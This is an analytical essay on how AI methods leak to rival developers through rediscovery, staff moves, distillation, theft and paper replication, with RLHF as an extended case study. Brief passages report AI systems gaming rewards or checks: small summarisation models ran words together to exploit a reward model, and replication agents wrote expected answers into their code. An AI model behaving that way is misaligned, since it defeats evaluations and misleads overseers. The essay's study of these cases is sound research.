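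The earlier work that the groups shared matters more than contact between them. Two of the three safety cases descend from the same paper on emergent misalignment, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. In each safety case, a published result raised an obvious next question and several groups answered it. If Betley and colleagues had not published their finding of emergent misalignment, two rival groups would have been much less likely to arrive at inoculation prompting in the same autumn. When a developer's method is one step from public work, rivals may be close behind, but these cases offer little reason to expect that when the method depends on a result only the developer has.

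The gaps are also shorter than we would expect from independent search. Suppose five teams start work when the ancestor appears, and each finds the method at a constant rate with an average wait of 60 months. The first discovery then takes 12 months on average, and the second takes another 15 because only four teams are still looking. Under these assumptions, the gap between the first and second discoveries should usually be at least as long as the wait for the first.

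The real gaps between first and second discoveries are much shorter. The first sparse autoencoder paper on language models came a year after Anthropic's superposition paper, and the second came a few weeks later. The first full version of speculative decoding came four years after its precursor, and the second came two months later. This may be partly because research projects take a fairly predictable time, so teams that start together tend to finish together. Contact between the teams would also shorten the gaps. Discoveries made close together may also be more likely to be noticed, which would make the gaps in known cases shorter than is typical.

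### Why published pairs have short gaps

When a paper appears, a team that has nearly finished work on the same method has a strong incentive to release it quickly, before its results look like a copy. A team that is a year behind usually drops the project or builds on the paper. The gaps between published rediscoveries are therefore short, almost regardless of how long rivals would have taken on their own.

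Suppose a second discovery becomes public only if it comes within two months of the first. If the average wait is 12 months, about 15% of methods will have a second discoverer on record, and the average gap in those cases will be just under one month. If the average wait is ten years, the share falls to 1.7%, but the average gap is still about one month. The gap is therefore almost useless for estimating the rediscovery rate. The share of methods with a second discoverer is much more informative, but it can't be calculated from a list of famous pairs or from Merton's list of multiples. To estimate it, someone would have to take a full set of methods, such as the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, and look for a second team behind each one.

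Failures to match a rival's method are even harder to find. A company that tries for a year and gives up has no reason to announce it, and outsiders may not know that an unmatched method exists. Such cases never enter the data. OpenAI's o1 is more informative than the published pairs because its method stayed secret, so rivals had to keep looking. But o1 is well known partly because rivals matched it.

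A second team may also rediscover only part of what the first one learned. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, while prompts mentioning only evil worked less well. Wichers and colleagues found that developers can quickly choose a prompt by picking the one that most strongly produces the bad behaviour before training. The teams' results conflict on mixed data. When half of Tan's examples were harmless, an instruction that asked for malice did little, and the prompt had to describe the condition that triggered the bad behaviour. Wichers used one prompt on every example in data that was also half harmless, and it worked well. A rival that had found the idea on its own would still gain something from reading either paper, so the marginal leakage from sharing it would be small but above zero.

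### How unpublished methods reach rivals

Rivals can learn about an unpublished method from the product, from each other's staff, from rumour, from the model's outputs, or by theft.

A product can show that something is possible. Anyone who used o1 could see that a model improves when it works through a problem at length, and OpenAI's announcement named reinforcement learning as the means. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore knew what kind of answer to look for, as the inventors of RSA did after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Products reveal some safety methods more than others. Users notice at once if a model follows instructions better than its competitors, but a product is unlikely to reveal that its developer reads the model's internal features to check it for deception.

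Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. British law restricts these agreements less, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some staff in Britain under them for up to a year. A company that pays a researcher not to work for 12 months presumably expects much of the researcher's knowledge to lose its value in that time.

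Employees may not take files, and companies sometimes sue when they suspect someone has. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material before taking a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it included too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to amend it. The dispute does not establish that any method passed between the companies. Lawsuits over copied files also miss what is probably the most common leak, a researcher's memory of which approaches failed, which can save a new employer months of work.

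Rumours usually carry less detail, but rivals can use them to decide what to work on. Press reports of Q* came ten months before o1, which gave any rival that took them seriously ten extra months to assign people to the problem. Safety research teams often share drafts before publication, as Cunningham's team did with an Anthropic researcher, so a method can be widely known among specialists before it is published.

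A rival can also train its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though their base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting millions of Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation gives the rival some of the capability but not the method. In the formula, it lowers c, the monthly value of the method to the rival, because the rival already has part of the gain. It doesn't change how long the rival waits for the method.

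Theft may take years to come to light. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying files about the company's AI supercomputers in May 2022. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. If a Google competitor had matched some of that technology in 2023, an observer at the time could easily have taken it for an independent discovery.

### How long industrial secrets last

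Nobody has published a measured leak rate for AI methods. The classic figures on leakage between firms come from the economist Edwin Mansfield, who collected data from 100 American firms in 1985. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop new technology within 12 to 18 months, and they learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

If an AI method leaked as fast as Mansfield's products and processes, the leak rate would be about 1/12 per month. For a method that takes three months to rebuild and stays useful for two years, publication would then give rivals only 7.7 extra months of use, even if no rival rediscovered it. That is almost two-thirds less than the gross leakage of 21 months. The 10% yearly chance of being scooped that Clancy imagined for important academic papers would reduce the gross leakage by only about a tenth. Rivals may therefore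 be more likely to get a method through a leak than by rediscovering it.

AI developers differ from Mansfield's firms in ways that both slow and speed the spread of methods. Competitors can buy a machine or a drug and take it apart, but using a model over the internet reveals little about how its developer trained it. However, AI researchers change jobs often, and many of them know one another.

A rival's staff can also learn of a method long before the company does anything with it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long American firms took to cite one another's work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology, several times longer than the delays in Mansfield's survey. Mansfield asked when rivals knew something, whereas a citation shows when someone visibly built on it. AI developers move faster than either group of firms, but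 the gap between the two delays is a reason not to assume that a rival starts to benefit from a method as soon as it leaks.

### How far open models lag behind

Researchers can also measure how quickly rivals catch up overall. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while the strongest closed models are available only through their makers' services. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

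The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

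Epoch AI gives two reasons why these figures may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. The lag varies by skill. Articles listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average of three months overall.

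By these figures, followers usually match a closed model on public tests within about half a year of its release, using some combination of methods, data and computing power. If the closed model's performance depended on secret methods, followers must have worked them out, obtained them or found substitutes in that time.

The lag still doesn't measure how long rivals take to rediscover any one method. A follower can match a model's overall score without finding the method, by using more data, a substitute technique or answers from the leader's model. It can also have the method and remain behind because it has fewer chips. A method that mainly makes a model safer, or only slightly more capable, may hardly affect the score, in which case the lag gives no evidence of when rivals obtained it. Epoch AI also measures the lag from a model's release, so it misses any months in which the developer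 used the method privately.

Treating the lag as a rival's average wait would also make the answer depend heavily on the figure chosen. If rebuilding takes three months and the method stays useful indefinitely, publication gives the rival 1.9 extra months of use for an average wait of four months and 4.6 for an average wait of seven months.

Followers also catch up partly by reading others' published work. Open-weight developers use published methods, and several groups rebuilt DeepSeek-R1's training from its paper. Because many developers publish, a four-month lag doesn't show that followers would still be four months behind if the leaders stopped publishing.

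## How fast a published method is rebuilt

A rival's engineers can start on a method the day a developer publishes it, but they still have to get it working on their own models. This rebuilding time is r in the leakage formula. For published AI work, it has ranged from days to more than two years, depending on what the publication left out and what the rival already had.

### What a paper leaves out

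A paper reveals its central idea and usually some evidence that the idea works. A rival with both can skip the search and avoid risking a year on something that may be hopeless. The German physicists who gave up on graphite lacked that evidence. Most AI papers also describe the recipe, meaning the training steps and settings (hyperparameters), such as how far to adjust the model after each batch of examples. Some authors release their code, data or finished model too. No paper contains all the know-how, such as how to recognise early that a training run has gone wrong.

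*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traces how other organisations came to have models like GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and in Cottier's view lacked only the insight that such a large model would be so useful and that the gains from scale were so predictable. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper.

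Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and took 23 months. Its model, OPT-175B, was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote. He thinks the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by finding people with experience of training models this large. Data and ideas held nobody up for long, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public.

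Copying GPT-3 was much cheaper than inventing it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed and preliminary runs, while Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. The job was therefore getting cheaper during some of the 23 months Meta took, and a rival with more money could have done it sooner.

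The details authors publish or withhold seem to matter less. Cottier estimates that a full list of hyperparameters saves about 8% of the computing cost of copying a GPT-3-like model. When EleutherAI built a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, using GPT-3's published settings saved it about a month, while the lack of public training code delayed it by about two months and the lack of a large public dataset by about four weeks. The missing code delayed Meta by only about two weeks. These are one researcher's estimates, with wide ranges (one to six months for EleutherAI's delay from the missing code), though he consulted about 17 people who had worked on large language models.

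Publication dates can be a poor guide to how long rebuilding takes. DeepMind finished Gopher, its answer to GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, but did not publish the Gopher paper until December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

Cottier also guessed that, without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have produced either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the research on scale behind it after six months, with a 90% range of one to 18. The effect on leakage depends on which of the two the rival would have produced. If DeepMind would have found the idea after six months, it would still have needed seven more to build Gopher, so publication brought Gopher forward by the full six months. If DeepMind would have had a finished model after six months on average, the formula gives only 1.9 months of added use, because DeepMind would often have had its own model before it could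 copy OpenAI's. Both figures assume that DeepMind would have been first. If another company had been first and kept quiet, publication would have added more.

### One recipe, different results

Two Brown University students with no experience with language models rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate that training cost about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They released their model in August, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI released its own largest version more than two months later, on 5 November, as the last step of its staged release (OpenAI, *GPT-2*, 2019).

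The students could work quickly because they reused another research group's published code for Grover, a similar model, with almost the same hyperparameters. Recreating the data was harder. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned the text, and the students failed in several attempts to reach GPT-2's developers. Their model still scored about as well as OpenAI's on most test datasets.

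*Addendum* evaluates another attempt to rebuild GPT-2, which failed. The builder used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but thought the result wrote worse than GPT-2's smallest version, which has 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) against 1.5 billion in the largest. The builder blamed differences in setup and hyperparameters, and believed they would be easy to fix. The $50,000 figure is therefore the cost of a successful attempt. Gokaslan and colleagues concluded that an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could copy GPT-2, which may be true of people who had Grover's code and some luck with the settings.

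Know-how mattered most in reproducing OpenAI's work on summaries. In September 2020 OpenAI reported training models with human feedback to summarise Reddit posts. People picked the better summary from each pair, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and the summarising model was then trained to score well with it. Three and a half years later, in March 2024, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which presented what they called the first open reproduction of OpenAI's finding that results improve steadily as the models get larger.

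OpenAI had released more than is usual, including its data, much of its code and one trained model. Even so, Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that a rebuilder has to get right. One is to pad short texts to a standard length with a different marker from the one that shows where a text ends. Programmers often use the same marker for both, but then training ignores it and the model never learns to stop writing. Another is the formula for the reward model's starting values, which was missing a square root in OpenAI's paper and was correct only in the code. The team had to guess at some steps. For instance, OpenAI trained on a million examples from a set of 116,722 posts, so it had presumably gone through the posts about eight times.

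Even with these details right, two of the team's smallest models learned to score highly with the reward model by running their words together without spaces. GPT-3.5, which the researchers used as a judge, preferred these models' summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best large model.

A company would have needed much less than three and a half years to rebuild the method. By 2024, several companies were already selling models trained with human feedback, and they had no reason to publish a reproduction. The three and a half years were the time it took before someone had the time, the money and a reason to do the work in public.

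Outsiders needed far less time to rebuild DeepSeek-R1's method because it was simple. DeepSeek released the model and its paper on 20 January 2025. Within a week, a group led by Jiayi Pan, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that similar training had taught a small model to try out and check its own answers in a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. Other groups reported similar results with small models and school mathematics around the same time, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started a public project to rebuild the whole process.

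These small rebuilds confirmed that the method worked, but they did not produce anything as capable as R1. DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the base model's training text included so much mathematics and code that it contained many worked examples of reasoning. A rival with a different base model might need to adjust the method or might get weaker results. Few rivals had to find out quickly, because R1 was free to download. A developer that shares a safety method normally keeps its model private, so its rivals would have to do the full-scale work, and the R1 rebuilds don't show how long that takes.

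### Constitutional AI at DeepSeek

Rivals also adopt methods designed for safety. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a way to train a model with less human labelling. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow them, and later judges which of two answers follows them better. Those judgements replace human ones in training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the wider field, describes the constitution as a prompt that specifies which responses are desirable.

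Two years later DeepSeek used the approach in DeepSeek-V3, the model it later built R1 from. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a computer can check the answers to some coding and mathematics problems, but writing such checks for more general requests is impractical. For those requests DeepSeek had the model vote on its own answers and used the votes as the score. It reported "notable alignment effects" and much better results in subjective evaluations, but gave no figure for the gain.

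DeepSeek used Anthropic's safety method as a general source of training feedback, partly to make its model's answers better. The procedure works with any principles, so a rival can keep it and replace Anthropic's published principles about avoiding harm with ones about being clear, thorough or persuasive. DeepSeek said it added "constitutional inputs" to steer the model but did not list them, so an outsider can't tell how much of the effect had to do with safety.

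The two years between the papers overstate the time DeepSeek needed to rebuild the method, which was probably short. The company did not exist until 2023, and it probably took up the method when it had a model good enough to act as its own judge. The method needs no new hardware and little data from people, so a rival with a capable model can start with the idea and a page of principles. For a method like this, r is close to zero, and the leakage depends almost entirely on how soon the rival would have thought of using a model as a judge.

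### Imitation in other industries

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Mansfield later wrote in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. At that ratio, a rival would need about seven months to copy a method that took ten months to develop.

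Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, copying took either less than 40% of the original time or longer than the original. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the inventor had know-how from related products that its patents did not reveal. Rivals had already copied 34 of the 48 products. For the other 14, the researchers used the inventing firm's estimate of what copying would take, and a firm may overestimate how hard its work is to copy.

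Patents work partly like publications, because an inventor has to disclose how the invention works in return for legal protection. Patents generally raised the cost of copying, by a median of 11% for the patented products. But for two unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster by forcing them to reveal information they had kept secret. Publishing a safety method usually discloses how it works without giving it legal protection.

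Mansfield's ratios are probably too high for AI methods. He measured copying time up to the product's launch, including the time to build plants and start manufacturing, which a training method doesn't need. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about 12% as much on computing for OPT-175B as OpenAI had on GPT-3, far below Mansfield's 65%, though newer chips explain much of that.

### AI agents that rebuild papers

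AI agents, which are language models that can write programs, run them and act on the results, can now do part of the rebuilding. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference, working from scratch and without looking at the original code. One of each paper's authors helped write its marking scheme, and the 20 schemes contain 8,316 separate requirements. These cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran and whether the results match. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent met, so an agent earns credit for correct code even if its experiment failed. To catch invented results, the researchers ran each agent's code again on a fresh machine before another language model marked it.

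The best agent in the main test, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from quitting early. Eight people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning also attempted four of the papers, with three attempts per paper. On three of these papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it hardly improved afterwards, and the people overtook it after about a day.

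Even specialists who had clarifications from the original authors met fewer than half the requirements in 48 hours. But the marking schemes cover most of a paper's experiments, and a rival that only wants the method for its own model can skip many of those.

By 2026 agents were much better at the easiest kind of rebuilding, rerunning code that the authors have released and that is known to work. In September 2026 Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested four agents on 100 papers from a 2025 conference, including many whose code no one had checked. For each paper they chose one central result, and the agent had to match it within a set margin. The best agent's success rate depended on what the authors had released:

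| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The three groups contain different papers, and those without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the code. The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the difference between the first and the last is probably real. People also struggle without code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' programs.

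The agents cost only about $12 a run, or $66 for each success. They rarely ran out of computing time, and failed runs used only 29% of their allowance on average. Their most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's figures. They rarely succeeded on larger experiments. In the most expensive group, which allowed up to 96 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, one run in 48 succeeded, and a leading developer's training runs are far larger than that.

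These results probably understate what a well-equipped rival could do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to limit costs. OpenAI now includes a ten-paper version of PaperBench when it tests whether its models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, could speed up AI research.

Developers can also train or instruct an agent to replicate papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) introduced Faraday, an agent that directs OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.5 much as a researcher would. Its developers set 310 tasks from 100 papers, and each task asks for one figure that the agent has not seen. Experts rated Faraday's work above that of Claude and Codex, and said it was less likely to write the expected answer into its program. But they compared the agents only on attempts where an automated judge had already favoured Faraday, so their ratings do not show how often it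 does better overall. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) provides reusable instructions for replicating papers, with twelve worked examples. Anyone can download the instructions and load them into Codex or Claude Code.

### What faster rebuilding does to leakage

If agents cut rebuilding times, publication adds more leakage, by an amount that depends on how long the rival would otherwise have waited. The table applies the formula on the assumption that the method stays useful indefinitely.

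| Average wait without publication | Months of use that publication adds if rebuilding takes 6 months | 3 months | 1 month | No time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| 30 months | 24.6 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

When rivals would soon find a method on their own, cutting the rebuilding time from three months to one nearly triples the leakage, from 0.4 to 1.2 months. When a rival would have taken 30 months to find it, the same cut adds only 7%, because the rival gets the method more than two years early either way. The developer should therefore focus on estimating how long rivals would take. If they would take years, a two-month error in the rebuilding time hardly changes a decision about the method.

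Rebuilding time matters more for methods that soon go out of date. If a method is useful for only six months and a rival would have taken 30 months on average to find it independently, cutting the rebuilding time from three months to one raises the rival's expected added use from 2.6 months to 4.5.

Faster rebuilding by AI agents also matters for rivals that could hardly use the paper before. In an earlier example, a weak developer needed 30 months to rebuild a method that would be out of date in 24, so publication gave it nothing. If agents let that developer rebuild the method in three months, and it would never have found the method alone, publication gives it 21 months of use. Agents therefore add to the rivals a publisher has to consider, and the new ones are those least likely to have found the method themselves. But agents may also find results without a paper, which would shorten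 the time rivals need to find a method independently and so reduce what publication adds.

A developer can lengthen the rebuilding time by publishing the paper without the code, but the gain is usually small. If this raises a rival's rebuilding time from one month to three, and the rival would have taken 12 months on average to find the method independently, leakage falls from 11.0 months to 9.3. Withholding code cuts leakage by a larger share when the rival would have found the method quickly, but in those cases there is little leakage to prevent.

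Withholding code also delays the people the developer wants to help. Cottier estimates that missing code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI by two months. University researchers and small safety groups have resources closer to EleutherAI's, so they would probably lose more time than the large companies the developer is trying to slow down.

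## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a test case

Critics of publishing safety work often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard part of commercial chatbots. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early RLHF work, argued online with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, about how much that research had sped up AI. Their exchange was a rare attempt to quantify how much a real safety method had advanced capabilities, and how much of that would have happened anyway.

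### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict text from the web, which does not teach it to do what a user asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with more writing assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions:

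1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

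The reward model gives each answer a score, r. For two answers to the same prompt, A and B, it estimates the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

In the third step, training raises the score minus a penalty:

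r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / ρ(answer))

π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, ρ is the probability that it gave the same answer before step 3, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained simple systems on people's preferences since at least 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that they followed the basic approach of two earlier papers. Their contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. From about an hour of these choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify as a formula.

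Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. The 2017 paper gave other researchers evidence that the approach could work, which may have been more useful to them than the idea itself. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote it together, so two competing laboratories had the method from the start.

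Christiano tried RLHF on language models in mid-2017, but the results did not look promising enough to continue. Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to a version of GPT-2. People preferred story continuations from a model trained on only 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarizing was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because copying is an easy way to avoid mistakes. OpenAI got better summaries in 2020, in the work that outsiders took three and a half years to reproduce in public.

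InstructGPT followed in early 2022. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way on conversations.

By then the method had been public for more than five years, so RLHF can't show how long rivals take to find a withheld method. Christiano and Habryka were mostly arguing about an earlier decision, whether safety researchers should have developed RLHF at all.

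### The estimates

Christiano said that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He thought his team did it before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have done it once it mattered. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

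Habryka thought RLHF deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success because it was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He compared ChatGPT's effect, including the race it set off between Google and Microsoft, to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

| Who | What would have been missing | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI arrives perhaps a few days later |
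| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI arrives 1–4 weeks later |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | About $10 billion less investment, and powerful AI arrives 8–16 weeks later |
| Habryka | RLHF's part in ChatGPT | At least half of ChatGPT's impact is lost |

All of these figures are guesses. Christiano's few days and Habryka's 8–16 weeks aren't directly comparable, because the first is for the effect of one person's research and the second is for the effect of a product, ChatGPT. For ChatGPT itself, Habryka's figure is four to eight times Christiano's. If RLHF accounts for half of that effect, Habryka's figure for RLHF alone is four to eight weeks. Christiano didn't estimate RLHF's share, but he thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it. If the share were a tenth, his figure for RLHF would be less than three days.

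The $10 billion figure caused the sharpest exchange but mattered least. Christiano first called it unreasonable, partly because he thought it referred to OpenAI. Habryka meant all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of 2–5% on that total. Another participant doubted that the largest companies could spend that much so quickly and suggested $50 billion between them, which would make $10 billion an increase of about a fifth.

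Christiano and Habryka disagreed more about how much the extra investment would speed up AI. Christiano thought a lasting 2–5% increase in investment might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than one week. Habryka guessed that this particular money would do three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly into building very advanced systems. That multiplier, which he said he was hugely uncertain about, turns Christiano's one to two weeks into three to ten and accounts for most of the gap between them. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than his multiplier implies.

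Christiano also thought Habryka should ask how far ChatGPT had moved spending forward in time (marginal leakage), instead of counting the $10 billion as new money (gross leakage). He argued that people had underestimated language models and would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT. This justifies giving the release of ChatGPT less credit, but it is little reason to do the same for RLHF, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF too.

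Counterfactuals that remove more from history show larger effects. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes a world in which nobody founded an AI company out of concern for safety, and the public learns about language models in 2025. The scenario is written as fiction, and it removes OpenAI and DeepMind as well as RLHF, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Whether inevitable work can matter

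One commenter thought Christiano's defence undermined itself, arguing that his work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because it made AI more capable. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". By the commenter's reasoning, he said, scaling up language models would also make no difference to when advanced AI arrives, because somebody would have done it eventually. He added that any harm from the work would still have to be weighed against the good it did.

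The reply is correct, but Christiano still needs a reason to think that having RLHF early did more for safety than for capabilities. He argued that researchers can't easily study the harder safety problems until somebody has solved the basic ones, and that more ambitious proposals use the same technical ingredients as RLHF. He also thought RLHF had little commercial value in its first years, so safety researchers could use it before companies did, which is a version of the argument from two clocks.

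Christiano gave evidence against the first reason. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size and only started working later. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

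The second reason depends on when rivals would have started looking. Suppose a method becomes commercially useful 60 months after publication, and a rival needs an average of 24 months of searching to find it. If the rival had been searching the whole time, there would be only an 8% chance that it still lacked the method in month 60, and publication would give it an average of two extra months of commercial use. But companies rarely search for something they can't yet sell. If the rival would have started only in month 60, publication gives it an average of 24 extra months. Publishing long before a method is commercially useful therefore doesn't keep leakage small if nobody else would have been looking for it in the meantime.

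Christiano would answer that once RLHF mattered, so many people would have wanted it that the wait would have been short. If the wait from month 60 averaged four months, publication would add four months. Habryka, by contrast, recalled that people who worked on RLHF had earlier defended the work by saying it might well not happen without them. He also recalled Christiano reasoning that if RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck, more people interested in capabilities would already be working on it, though he said he might be misremembering. Christiano said he had never thought that RLHF would not happen.

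### Who else had RLHF

Habryka's best evidence was that, apart from Anthropic, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out. He said that was a year and a half after GPT-3's release, but it was two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

He left Anthropic out because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-written both the 2017 paper and the 2019 paper that applied RLHF to GPT-2. Anthropic published its own RLHF assistant in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. The InstructGPT paper describes an earlier Anthropic paper on language assistants as concurrent work, but Amanda Askell, the first author of that earlier paper, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

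By September 2022, DeepMind had also trained a chatbot, Sparrow, with RLHF, though it did not release it to the public. DeepMind's work was no more independent than Anthropic's. Three DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on fine-tuning language models with human feedback, later moved to DeepMind. As far as the public record shows, the three laboratories that had RLHF assistants before ChatGPT all drew on the same small group of people.

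The best case of independent discovery comes from outside the large laboratories. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues, mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, looked for a better way to train programs that summarise news articles. Researchers usually rewarded such programs for sharing words with a human-written summary, but this score barely distinguished the best summaries from mediocre ones. The team instead trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the resulting summaries above those of the leading systems.

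"Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries" appeared in September 2019, the same month as the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who called it concurrent work. Its best reward model used the same comparison formula as RLHF. Its review of related work traces the idea through research on summaries and translation and does not mention the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Because its goal was better summaries, not safer AI, it is good evidence that people interested only in capabilities would have found the central idea.

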